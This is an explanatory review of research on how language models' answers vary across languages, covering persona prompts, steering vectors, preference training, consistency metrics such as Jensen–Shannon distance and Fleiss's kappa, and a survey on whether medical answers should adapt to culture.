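# Asking a language model to answer as a speaker of another language: effects on consistency, costs and alternatives

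## Why a model's answers change with the language, and how they can be changed

Large language models often answer the same question differently when it is asked in another language. They also often fail to change an answer that should change. For example, in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, what colour a pumpkin is. They asked in Japanese and requested a one-word answer. GPT-4o answered "orange", which is right for the United States, but pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. When the researchers asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green". Japanese learners of English often make the opposite mistake and answer "green" when asked in English, although they give the right colour when asked about America.

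So GPT-4o could give the Japanese fact when the question named the country, but asking in Japanese was not enough. A persona prompt works on the same principle but is longer. It tells the model to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a native speaker of a language or a typical person from a country. The user adds it to the question without changing the model itself.

People try persona prompts to improve cross-lingual consistency, the degree to which a model gives the same answer to the same question in different languages, whether or not the answer is right. Consistency is not always desirable. For example, GPT-4o would presumably have answered "orange" to the pumpkin question in English too, so its Japanese answer was consistent but wrong for most people who would ask in Japanese. Inconsistency is a fault when the right answer is the same in every language, as with the capital of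 Canada.

### How a multilingual model gets from question to answer

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the lists for the current token and the earlier ones to compute a correction, which it adds to the current token's list. Researchers call the numbers at any point activations and the running total the residual stream. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, has 34 layers and 2,560 numbers per token.

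After the last layer, the model converts the list of numbers for the final token into a probability for every token it could write next. It usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. The answer distribution is how often each answer appears over many tries. Changing the language can shift this distribution without removing any answer.

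The usual account, summarised in *When Meanings Meet* (2026), is that a model's early layers map the input language into a shared space of concepts, its middle layers work on those concepts, and its late layers map the result into the output language. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) illustrates this with a simple experiment. Researchers asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages. Each time, the same internal features (recurring patterns of activation with a recognisable meaning) became active for smallness and oppositeness. These triggered a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question.

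*Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) followed factual questions through two older models layer by layer. It used the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's final conversion step to a middle layer to show which word the model would write if it stopped there. In LLaMA2, the correct answer began to rise in the ranking at about layer 12, both in English and in the language of the question. At layer 28, the English word began to fall while the word in the question's language kept rising. English made up 89.7% of LLaMA2's training text, and when the question was in Chinese, the words the lens showed in the middle and upper layers were mostly English. In BLOOM, whose training text was 31.3% English, they were a mixture of English, French, Spanish and other languages in Latin script.

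Some researchers conclude from such results that models translate into English, reason there and translate back. Others hold that the middle layers contain concepts shared across languages, and that these lean towards English because the training text did. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) tested how far this shared space depends on English in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They trained small models on mixtures of five languages, with English making up 20% to 90% of the text, and one more model on only French, German, Arabic and Chinese. The twelve-layer models all had features common to the languages in the middle layers and language-specific features in the early and late layers, and so did the model trained without English. A shared space can therefore form without English, though English can still dominate its contents.

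*Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) is the most recent study of where in a model the language and content of an answer are set. Qian and Scherrer took sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the final token's activation from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. When the good run was a translation into English, copying at layer 15 or 16 of Gemma 3 4B switched the output to English, whether or not the activation came from the same sentence. From layer 17, the copied activation also carried content. On a reading test, copying from the same question raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while copying from a different question left it near chance. When the target was a language other than English, the output language settled only around layer 24. Two other models showed the same order of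 English first, then content, then other languages. The pull towards English therefore comes before the content of the answer, which fits the pumpkin example, although these experiments tested the language of the output and not whose facts it contains.

However, the space is only partly shared. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, ran parallel sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and French through Llama 3.2 1B. In the first, middle and last layers, 98% to 99% of the sentences were closest to the average for their own language, so this model's middle layers still contain information about the language. This is compatible with a shared space, because the 2,048 numbers that represent a sentence at each layer can encode both its meaning and its language.

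The effect of model size is less clear. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, found that larger versions of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 worked more in the language of the question and less in the English-like shared space. In most of their tests, the further a model moved from that space for a given language, the less accurate and consistent its answers in that language were, though the link weakened in larger models. Anthropic reports the opposite trend, with Claude 3.5 Haiku sharing more than twice the proportion of features between languages that a smaller model did. The two results may not conflict, because Lim and colleagues read words off the activations while Anthropic compared features. Apart from Anthropic's, all these observations come from open models of modest size, and the largest commercial models could differ.

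### Missing knowledge and wrong selection

Inconsistency has two main explanations, which call for different remedies. Either the model never learned the fact, or it learned the fact but gave a different answer.

Some knowledge is missing from the models themselves. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected exam questions in 91 languages from 86 countries and tested a range of models on them, both in the original language and in English translation. They called a question "knowledge-dark" if 23 models together did no better than chance in either version. Of the questions about regional facts, 13.6% were knowledge-dark, and among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares. No instruction can draw out knowledge a model lacks, so on such questions a persona prompt will at best produce a guess that sounds local.

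Selection can also fail when the model switches into the output language. When Wang and colleagues asked LLaMA2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, its middle layers pointed to Ottawa, but after the switch into Chinese it answered Toronto. They found the same pattern across the wrong answers they examined. Replacing the last layers with a linear mapping fitted on correct answers raised average accuracy from 71.5% to 76.1% in LLaMA2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. Fine-tuning LLaMA2 on the same number of examples raised it by less than one percentage point. The gain from the mapping is hard to explain unless the models already contained many of the facts.

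In the pumpkin example, the model switched to Japanese correctly but lacked a strong enough cue about which country's pumpkins the user had in mind. Language is a weak cue to the country, since a question in Spanish about speed limits could concern Spain or Bolivia. A persona prompt that names a country supplies a stronger cue, but there is no obvious reason it would repair a faulty switch into another language.

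A model can also know an answer but fail to give it when asked in English. Romanou and colleagues examined regional questions that a model got right in only one of two versions, the original language or English. For the four commercial models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, 61% to 73% of these were right only in the original language. For open-weight models, which anyone can download, the share was 36% to 61%. Faulty translations may account for part of this. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) similarly reports that models recall facts better when they move between languages while working on a question.

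Some of the apparent inconsistency between languages is chance. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) argues that earlier work often overlooked variance: a model may favour the right answer in both languages but vary its answers more in one of them. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) reports significantly more variation between repeated runs in languages with fewer resources. Comparing one answer per language is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. Names are another source of inconsistency. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) reports that models are rarely consistent when they fail to connect the name of a person or place across languages, and that adding the English name to the question helped substantially.

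*PolyFact* (2026) interprets the earlier literature as showing that inconsistency often arises in the switch between languages rather than from missing knowledge. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, found that persona prompts containing none of the facts in question still shifted answers, and concludes that inconsistency is "at least partly a selection problem". The evidence supports little more than that, and even Manev's argument has a gap, because a model that changes its answers under a Bulgarian persona may be guessing at what sounds Bulgarian.

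### Ways to change the selection

Manev compared interventions of increasing depth on one model, Gemma 3 12B. They were meant to make the model give the same answers to English questions as it gives when asked in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. The target language is the language or culture whose answers the intervention is meant to produce.

The simplest intervention is a persona prompt, which is plain text placed before the normal instructions. Manev's begins "Adopt the perspective of a typical person born, raised, and currently living in", followed by the country. It then instructs the model to rely on what such a person would consider natural and correct, even if the question is in English. The model processes this text along with the question at every layer. The method doesn't require access to the model's internals, so anyone can try it on a commercial chatbot.

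Steering changes the activations directly. The researcher collects examples of the behaviour to encourage and of the behaviour to discourage, runs both sets through the model, records the activations at one chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (mean activation on preferred examples) − (mean activation on rejected examples)

The result, v, is a steering vector, a list of numbers as long as the activation itself that marks a direction from one behaviour to the other. While the model answers, the researcher adds it to the residual stream at that layer:

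h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation the model computed, h′ is the activation passed to the next layer, and α sets how much of v is added. A negative α moves the activation in the opposite direction. In a toy model with two numbers per token, averages of (3, 1) and (1, 2) give v = (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1). With α = 0.5, an activation of (4, 4) becomes (4, 4) + 0.5 × (2, −1) = (5, 3.5).

What the vector captures depends largely on the examples used to compute it. Manev ran each English multiple-choice question twice, once with the answer the model was most likely to give in another language, such as Bulgarian, and once with its most likely answer in English. Veselovsky and colleagues compared questions with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey", so their vector captures roughly how a short statement of context changes the activations. Both methods require access to the model's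 internals, and trial and error to find a good layer and a good α.

Persona prompts and steering vectors are both inference-time interventions. They act while the model is in use, without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

Preference training goes further and changes what the model has learned. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the trainer supplies pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected, and adjusts the weights to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Manev confined the adjustments to an adapter, a small set of weights added to the original ones. In one version, the rejected answer was the one the model favoured in English, whether or not it was false.

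A user can also use native-language generation, which means asking the question and getting the answer in the target language instead of English. The answer can then be translated if the reader needs it.

Before choosing any of these, a user has to decide which answers should stay the same whatever the persona, such as the capital of Canada, and which should probably change, such as the usual hour for dinner. The user then has to test whether the persona prompt achieves this over repeated tries and in more than one language. An instruction that applies to every answer may also have unwanted effects, such as changing the model's accuracy on unrelated tasks or how readily it refuses requests, so the user has to check for these too. Even a persona prompt that does well on all these tests may do worse than steering, an adapter, or simply asking the question in Bulgarian.

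## Deciding what should stay the same, and measuring it

### Two goals with one name

Researchers use "consistency" for two goals that need different tests. One, Manev's, is to make a model's English answers agree with its answers in another language, such as Bulgarian. The Bulgarian answers are the standard, and only the English ones should change.

The other goal is to give one user the same answers in every language. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) describes a model whose instructions state that the user is British. The model answers the same literature question with "Shakespeare" in English and "Cervantes" in Spanish. Resck and colleagues count this as a failure to follow instructions, because the user's identity has not changed. The standard for both languages is the user's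 stated identity, so neither language has priority.

The two goals can require opposite answers. One of Manev's test questions is about when to have dinner and offers 6:30 or 7 p.m., which is usual in English-speaking countries, or 9:30 or 10 p.m., which is usual in Spain. If Spanish is the target language, the model should choose the late hour even when asked in English, whereas for a British user it should choose the early hour even when asked in Spanish. Manev uses the persona prompt as the intervention and tests whether it changes the English answers, while Resck and colleagues use it to state a fixed fact about the user and test whether changing the language still alters the answers.

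Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, use a third definition that involves no persona. When a prompt is translated into another language and the model's answers are translated back, those answers should have roughly the same distribution as its answers to the original prompt. Nobody can add up the probabilities of every possible answer, so in practice they compare how the model ranks a fixed list of candidates in each language. This definition suits facts that hold everywhere, but it doesn't specify which language's answers should change when two languages disagree.

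### Consistency, accuracy and persona adherence

A model can be equally accurate in two languages and still be inconsistent. Resck and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 60% in both but fails on different questions. With ten questions, it might get the last four wrong in English and the first four wrong in Spanish. It would then answer only two questions correctly in both languages, and its answers to the other eight would differ. A model that gets every question wrong but gives the same answers in both languages has perfect consistency and zero accuracy.

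Published consistency scores differ in whether they give credit when a model makes the same mistake in two languages. *MMA-ASIA* (2025) counts matching answers whether or not they are right. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* counts only answers that are identical and correct. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) takes the claims that a model judges correctly in English and reports the share that it also judges correctly in the other language, so shared mistakes don't raise the score.

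These choices can change a score a great deal. Suppose a model answers ten questions in English and Greek. It gives the right answer in both languages on five questions and the same wrong answer on three. It gets one of the remaining two right only in English and the other only in Greek. Its consistency is 80% by the first definition and 50% by the second. By the third it is 83%, because five of the six answers that were right in English were also right in Greek.

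Greater accuracy alone can also raise consistency, because two right answers to a question with only one right answer must match. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* therefore compares methods separately on questions answered correctly in both languages, in only one, and in neither. If a method makes answers more consistent even within these groups, greater accuracy cannot be the whole explanation. The last group is presumably the most informative, since two wrong answers may or may not match.

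Consistency can even rise while accuracy falls, so choosing a model by its consistency score alone can mean choosing the less accurate one. Liu and colleagues trained a model to agree with itself in English and Swahili, using a setting that controls how strongly each language is pulled towards the other. When they pulled English most strongly towards Swahili, the consistency score rose from 49.4 to 59.5, but English accuracy fell by 11.7 points and Swahili accuracy hardly changed. When they pulled Swahili towards English instead, consistency rose slightly less, to 56.6, but Swahili accuracy rose by 4.2 points and English accuracy held steady.

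Persona adherence, the degree to which answers fit the stated persona, is also distinct from consistency. Resck and colleagues imagine a user from Mexico who gets the typical American answer in every language. The answers are perfectly consistent but don't fit the persona. Another model might give Mexican answers only when the user writes in Spanish, so it adheres to the persona in one language but is inconsistent overall. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) reports a real case close to the first. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B had the highest consistency between English and local languages of the models compared (0.920), but it was among the worst at matching the cultures in question, and its answers did not adapt to the language of the prompt at all.

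A test of a persona prompt therefore needs at least two measures, one of agreement between languages and one of fit with the persona. If a question has a right answer, the test also needs to measure accuracy. Many everyday cultural questions have no single right answer, so researchers who study them rely heavily on the first two measures.

### Comparing two answer distributions

Because a model's answers vary from one try to the next, Manev took ten answers to each question at a temperature of 0.8 and ten more at 1.2. A higher temperature makes a model pick less likely words more often. Each try used one of five wordings of the question, chosen at random. The factual questions were open-ended, since a list of options would have tested recognition instead of recall. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, then converted every answer to a standard English form, so that "Francia" and "France" counted as the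 same answer whether or not France was correct.

The result is an answer distribution for each language. To compare two of them, Manev used the Jensen–Shannon distance (JSD), which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. If answer i has share pᵢ in one distribution and qᵢ in the other, and mᵢ is the average of the two shares, then:

JSD = √( ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ) )

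In an invented example, a chess player holds French and Russian citizenship. Asked ten times in English for the player's citizenship, the model answers "French" eight times and "Russian" twice. In the target language, it answers "French" three times and "Russian" seven times. The average shares are 0.55 for "French" and 0.45 for "Russian". The first sum, for English, is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.55) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.45), or about 0.198. The second, for the target language, is calculated the same way and is about 0.184. The average of the two sums is 0.191, and its square root is about 0.44.

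If adding a persona prompt to the English question makes the answers split five to five, the average shares become 0.4 and 0.6, and the distance falls to about 0.17. The English answers have moved most of the way towards those in the target language, although neither citizenship is wrong.

*Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) gives a plain interpretation of the quantity under the square root, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose one of the two languages, then shows you one answer from it. The divergence is the average amount of information that answer gives you about which language it came from. It ranges from zero, when the answer gives no information, to one bit, when the answer identifies the language with certainty. In the example, the divergence falls from 0.19 bits before the persona to 0.03 bits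 after it.

Distances from different studies are comparable only if they use the same logarithm base. Manev does not state the base, but it must be 2, because one reported distance is 0.853 and the maximum with natural logarithms is 0.833. For scale, Manev's distances between languages averaged 0.13 for questions about capitals and 0.41 for questions about occupations.

Small samples make distances look larger than they are. If a model is evenly split between two answers in both languages, two sets of ten answers will differ by roughly 0.15 on average, by chance alone. The 0.17 in the example is hardly more than that, so the persona might have closed the gap completely. Even the original gap is not quite conclusive, since an exact test shows that a difference that large would occur about 7% of the time if the underlying distributions were the same. *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts*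 (2023) derives a formula for this bias, which grows with the number of different items in the samples and shrinks as the samples get larger. Because there are more plausible answers for occupations than for capitals, part of the difference between them could be an artefact of this bias. One remedy is the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws answers at random from those already collected to measure how much the distance varies.

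Target probability mass, the share of the model's answers that fall on what the target language favours, is easier to interpret. For Manev's two-choice cultural questions, it is how often the model picks the option typical of the target country. Manev gives no formula for the open-ended factual questions. In the example, if the target is the most common answer in the target language, "Russian", the mass rises from 0.2 to 0.5 with the persona. If every answer that appears in the target language counted, the mass would be 1 with or without the persona. Anyone who reports this measure should therefore say which answers count as the target.

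Since results from a single question are so noisy, Manev used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare results on many questions before and after each intervention. The test ranks the changes by size and checks whether the improvements outweigh the declines by more than chance would produce. It shows whether there is an effect, but gives little information about its size.

Manev measured the size of the change with the common language effect size. This is the probability that a randomly chosen result with the intervention is closer to the target than a randomly chosen result without it, so 0.5 means no difference. It can understate how reliable an intervention is, because the two results usually come from different questions. For example, if the distances on three questions fall from 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, every question has improved. But of the nine ways to pair a new distance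 with an old one, six show an improvement, two are ties and one is worse. With ties counted as half, the effect size is 0.78.

### Measuring agreement across many languages

Resck and colleagues compared eight languages at once, using the model's most likely answer in each. Raw agreement can be measured as the share of language pairs with the same answer or the share of questions on which all languages agree, but a model can score well on both measures by giving the same answer to every question.

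*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested eight models on Swiss votes in German, French, Italian and Romansh. Grok and Qwen each gave the same answer in all four languages on 83.3% of the votes. Qwen answered yes about half the time in every language, whereas Grok answered yes between 6% and 17% of the time, depending on the language. If a model's answers in different languages were unrelated, Grok would still give the same answer in all four on about 61% of the votes, because it nearly always answered no. Qwen would do so on about 12%. The 83.3% score is therefore much stronger evidence of consistency across languages for Qwen than for Grok.

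Fleiss's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between several judges, corrects for this. Resck and colleagues treat each language as a judge:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, the share of language pairs with matching answers. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the model uses each answer overall. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For N questions and n languages, let c be the number of languages that give a particular answer to a particular question. Then:

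Pₒ = (sum of c(c − 1) over all questions and answers) / (N × n × (n − 1))

Pₑ = sum over all answers of (that answer's share of the N × n responses)²

Models sometimes give replies that are not among the options. Leaving these out makes a model look more consistent than it is. The Swiss comparison, for instance, dropped refusals, and the model Mistral refused 42% of the questions in Romansh. Resck and colleagues propose Singleton Fleiss's kappa, which puts each invalid reply in its own category so that it always counts as a disagreement.

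Here is an invented case with two questions and four languages:

| Question | Language 1 | Language 2 | Language 3 | Language 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | A | A | A |
| Second | A | B | B | invalid |

On the first question, the replies in all four languages are A, which contributes 4 × 3 = 12. On the second, the two Bs contribute 2 × 1 = 2, and the single A and the invalid reply contribute nothing. Observed agreement is 14 / (2 × 4 × 3) = 0.58. Of the eight replies, five are A, two are B and one is invalid, so chance agreement is (25 + 4 + 1) / 64 = 0.47. Kappa is (0.58 − 0.47) / (1 − 0.47), or about 0.22. Leaving out the invalid reply and averaging the agreement on the two questions would have raised observed agreement from 0.58 to 0.67.

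In this tiny example, the invalid reply adds 1/64 to chance agreement, which slightly lowers kappa. Resck and colleagues prove that this effect vanishes as the data grow. In their test set of 391 questions in eight languages, an invalid rate of 1% would add about three millionths to chance agreement.

If the model had instead answered AAAA to the first question and AAAB to the second, raw agreement would rise to 0.75. But kappa would be −0.14, because seven of the eight replies would be A, which puts chance agreement at 0.78. If all eight replies were A, both kinds of agreement would be 1 and the formula would divide zero by zero, so Resck and colleagues set kappa to 0 in that case. They found a milder form of this problem in practice, where worked examples in the prompt could raise raw agreement considerably but kappa much less.

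In a multiple-choice test, kappa is calculated from option letters, so it detects a model that always picks A but not one that always picks the American answer, which appears under different letters. Detecting that requires a measure of persona adherence. Kappa also drops when a model ignores the required format, so the rate of invalid replies should be reported alongside it. Kappa scores from multiple-choice and open-ended tests are not comparable. Chance agreement is about 0.25 with four options but below 0.01 when the model can write anything, and matching answers are also much rarer in open-ended tests.

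Kappa and JSD can also disagree about the same data. Suppose a model favours one answer by 51% to 49% in English and the other by the same margin in Greek. If kappa is calculated from the most likely answers, this counts as a full disagreement, although the distance between the distributions is only 0.02. If the model favours the same answer by 60% to 40% in English and 95% to 5% in Greek, this counts as an agreement, although the distance is 0.37. The distributions probably matter more to a user who will ask a question once and act on the answer.

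### When answers should differ

All these scores rise when answers match across languages, even on questions like the colour of pumpkins, where the answers should differ. Liu and colleagues warn that enforcing consistency too strictly could erase legitimate differences between cultures. Resck and colleagues recommend training for consistency only where a persona states which culture applies. Without one, they write, it is often appropriate for a model to adapt to the language of the question. *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude adapted in this way across six languages. In emotional support, Claude referred people in crisis to different institutions depending on the language, so making its answers more consistent could mean sending a Romanian speaker to an American helpline.

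A model can adapt to a language without adapting to the country, though. *The Alignment Veto* compared models' answers for 14 Arabic-speaking countries. The answers varied less between countries when the questions were in Arabic. Models gave the same answer for all 14 countries to 66.5% of the Arabic questions, compared with 46.5% of the English ones.

The disagreement about uniform answers has the highest stakes in medicine. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, reviewed the arguments and then surveyed professionals. Those who want uniform answers point out that medical evidence is international, that a drug works the same way whatever language the patient speaks, and that a model that gives worse advice in Hindi than in English puts people at risk. The review cites Xu and Hu (2026), who gave GPT-4o and Qwen3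 mental health tasks in Chinese and English. With Chinese prompts, the models made more stigmatising judgements and rated depression as less severe, which seems unlikely to help Chinese speakers.

Those who want adaptation reply that medical guidance depends on more than evidence. Bui and colleagues compare guidelines for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones. The American guideline combines bone density with a risk calculator that uses about ten variables, while German-speaking countries use a tool with around fifty more. Both are meant to identify patients at high risk of fractures, but a doctor in Munich needs the German one. The review also cites Dey and colleagues (2025), who examined a chatbot that gives Indian women information about sexual and reproductive health. Its answers lost marks on HealthBench, a supposedly universal test from OpenAI, for reasons such as dietary advice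 that did not match a list of fish sold in the United States.

In most multilingual medical tests, the correct answer is the same in every language, because the makers translate the questions and keep the original answers. Bui and colleagues found no test that separates questions with one answer everywhere from those whose answer depends on the country. They also found no study of whether patients do better with uniform or adapted answers, so advocates of either approach are arguing largely from assumption.

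The survey covered 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States: 170 medical professionals, 121 people who work in natural language processing and 57 anthropologists. It asked whether the answer to a medical question should be the same whatever language the question is in, or should follow the medical practices of that language's culture. At least 75% of anthropologists in each country favoured adaptation. The other two groups were divided. Among medical professionals, 35% chose adaptation in Germany, 47% in Spain and 57% in the United States. Only the German figure differed significantly from an even split, and the gap between Germany and the United States was also significant.

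Respondents were reacting to a rather blunt choice. Someone could want German guidelines for patients in Germany and still reject applying them to every question in German. Eight of the 44 relevant comments made this point, that a language is not a culture. The most common comment, from 13 people, was that the medical content should stay the same but how it is explained may vary. The survey also covered only three wealthy Western countries, and support for adaptation may be stronger where traditional medicine plays a larger part in care.

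A more useful approach is to check, for each question, whether the right answer would change if the person moved to another country but kept the same language, and whether it would change if they stayed at home but switched language. Moving could change the age at which cancer screening starts, so that answer should depend on the persona. It would not change how a drug works, so the persona should not affect that answer. Switching language alone would almost never change the right answer, apart from its wording and tone.

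Models asked what people in a country would prefer can overstate the preference for uniform answers. Bui and colleagues had 11 open-weight models answer the survey under personas such as a medical professional working in Spain. Under medical personas, the models chose uniform answers 84% of the time, compared with 54% for real medical professionals. Under language-processing personas they did so 80% of the time, compared with 61% for the real professionals. The models came close for anthropologists, at 16% compared with 19%.

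The models also got the differences between countries wrong. With English prompts, German and Spanish medical personas chose uniform answers in about 81% of runs and American ones in 96%, whereas the real Americans were the least likely to choose them. The language of the survey also affected the results. When asked whether the language of a question should affect the answer, Aya Expanse 32B chose uniform answers in all 180 Spanish runs, whatever the persona, but in only 4 of 180 German runs.

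## Writing the persona instruction

Published persona prompts range from four words to about fifty, and they ask for different things:

| Study | Part of the wording | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | "I live in Turkey" | Take into account where the user lives |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | "I am currently speaking English" | Take into account the user's language |
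| Resck and colleagues | "You are a person from Mexico" | Be someone of that nationality |
| Manev | "rely on what a typical Bulgarian would consider natural, correct, and factual" | Answer from a typical resident's beliefs |

### Country or language

A persona can name a country or a language, and the choice matters for languages spoken in many countries. Manev picked Spanish partly because it is spoken on both sides of the Atlantic, but set the Spanish persona in Spain, which leaves out Mexico. Resck and colleagues used eight nationalities, including Mexico but not Spain, so neither study's Spanish-speaking persona represents Spanish speakers in general. Algeria is the only Arabic-speaking country among the eight.

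Manev's target was the model's own answers in Spanish, which presumably reflect text from Mexico and Argentina as well as Spain. A persona from Madrid could answer exactly as people in Madrid do and still not match those answers, which affects how to read the results.

The alternative is to name only the language, as *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) did when it had models give advice as native speakers. The model then has to infer the country, and Veselovsky and colleagues tested how well models do that. Their questions had two options, typically one from the United States and one from France, Russia, Turkey or Bangladesh. Some asked which first name was more likely to be the user's, or which city the user probably lived in. Others were about customs, such as whether rakı or whiskey is the most common alcoholic drink "around here".

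The researchers asked seven models each question both in English, after a sentence such as "I live in Turkey", and in Turkish, with no mention of the country. They counted the Turkish option as correct in both cases. They call the difference in accuracy the explicit–implicit localization gap, because the English version states the cultural context and the Turkish version only implies it through the language. They also asked every question with the options in both orders, since models tend to favour one position.

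The gap was roughly 10 percentage points or more in 33 of the 35 combinations of model and country. The largest, 68 points, was for Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere, on questions about Bangladesh. Larger models had smaller gaps. Averaged over the five countries, the gap fell from 35 points for Gemma 2 9B to 22 for the 27B version, and from 37 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 20 for the 70B version.

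The larger models were mainly better at working out the country from the language; they didn't know more about these countries. In a companion comparison, both sizes of Gemma 2 scored 88% when the user stated the country. When the models had only the language to go on, the small one scored 60% and the large one 73%, where guessing would give 50%. A persona should therefore add less to today's largest models, but the largest model in this test was GPT-4o, from 2024.

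The gap is an imperfect measure. It compares English with another language, so a model that reads Bengali poorly will show a larger gap even if it infers that the user is probably in Bangladesh. Caution also counts against a model. When nobody had mentioned a country, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names. Declining seems reasonable, since a Turkish speaker may well live in Berlin.

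Offering only two options could also inflate the models' scores, because once the prompt indicates that the user isn't American, a model can get the answer by elimination. Veselovsky and colleagues therefore gave Gemma 2 9B a version with five options, one from each culture. It chose the right one 84% to 91% of the time when the prompt stated the country, so stating the country evidently does more than rule out the American option. When the language was the only clue, it was right 22% to 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

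Americans benefit from stating their country too. Adding "I live in the United States" to an English question raised the share of American answers by 16 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model. Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that English is too widely spoken to indicate one country. On these questions, English alone did not reliably lead models to give American answers, although it may in other cases, such as the orange pumpkin.

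Telling the model which language the user speaks often worked as well as naming the country. For GPT-4o, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, the two scores were within one percentage point of each other. Results for smaller models varied. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 90% with the country and 65% with the language, while Aya did better with the language. Each language in this test stood for a single country, so the test could not show how well this works for languages spoken in many countries, such as Spanish or Arabic. For those languages, a persona meant to produce one country's answers should name that country.

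### "You are" or "I live in"

A prompt can give the model a fact about the user, such as "I live in Turkey", and let it go on answering as an assistant. It can also tell the model to play someone, as in "You are a person from Mexico". Resck and colleagues use the second form, although the problem they describe is a model that serves a particular user badly. The two forms may well produce the same answer to a question about breakfast, but their answers can differ when a typical person would be wrong. A user in Mexico who asks for the capital of Australia wants the correct answer, Canberra, but a model faithfully imitating a typical person from Mexico, or from almost anywhere else, might answer "Sydney".

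Manev's wording goes furthest towards imitation. It tells the model to ground its background knowledge entirely in one country's culture and education, and to give what a typical national would consider factual, which is a request for beliefs rather than the truth. In the factual tests, the next instruction is to give one correct answer, so the model has two standards and no guidance on which to apply when popular belief is mistaken. Gemma 3 12B evidently didn't take the persona literally, since its answers to ordinary factual questions hardly changed, but a model that follows instructions more strictly might do so.

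The forms also describe different people. Someone who lives in Turkey may have moved there last year, and a person from Mexico may have left at the age of five. Manev's typical person was born and raised in the country and still lives there, which excludes emigrants and immigrants. Residence matters for a question about recycling bottles, but upbringing matters more for one about nursery rhymes.

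A third option is observer framing, in which the user asks the model how an average person from Bulgaria would answer, without telling it to be that person. The user is then explicitly asking for beliefs, so this framing suits questions about opinions and habits better than questions of fact.

Someone who wants local customs and correct facts could say so directly: "The user lives in Bulgaria. Where the answer depends on the country, answer for Bulgaria. Otherwise, give the correct answer." None of these three studies tested a wording like this or compared "you are" with "I live in" on the same questions, so the case for "I live in" is based on what the words mean rather than on measurements.

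### A short label or a full description

To see how little context is enough, Veselovsky and colleagues put one local word in front of each of the translated questions. They chose the word at random from the names of a dish, a city, the currency and a cultural object. For Turkey, these were baklava, Istanbul, lira and nazar (a charm against the evil eye).

One word cut the gap by about half, from 28 points to 15 on average across all models and countries. The gap fell from 34 to 9 for Gemma 2 9B on questions in French, and from 47 to 13 for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B in Russian. In a few cases the word helped little or not at all. Gemma 2 9B's gap in Bengali only fell from 27 to 24, and Llama 3.1 70B's, which was already small at 11, rose to 12.

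Some of this improvement may reflect how easy the test was. "Istanbul" nearly gives away the answer to a question about which city the user lives in, although only about 28% of the questions were of that kind. Baklava is as Greek as it is Turkish, but the word was enough to steer the model away from an American option. The researchers didn't report the one-word test with five options, so it's unclear how precisely a single word identifies a country.

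A persona can apparently be as short as a plain statement of residence, because most of these models already had the local answer and needed only a hint about which country was meant. It makes sense to start with "I live in Bulgaria" and add to it only if testing shows a benefit. However, even stating the country made the models' stories more alike and more stereotyped.

The one-word result also means that unintended cues can affect a model's answers. A user who mentions borscht may get Russian answers to the next question. A persona that describes a typical Spaniard's favourite dish also adds a cue, which could make the answers more clichéd.

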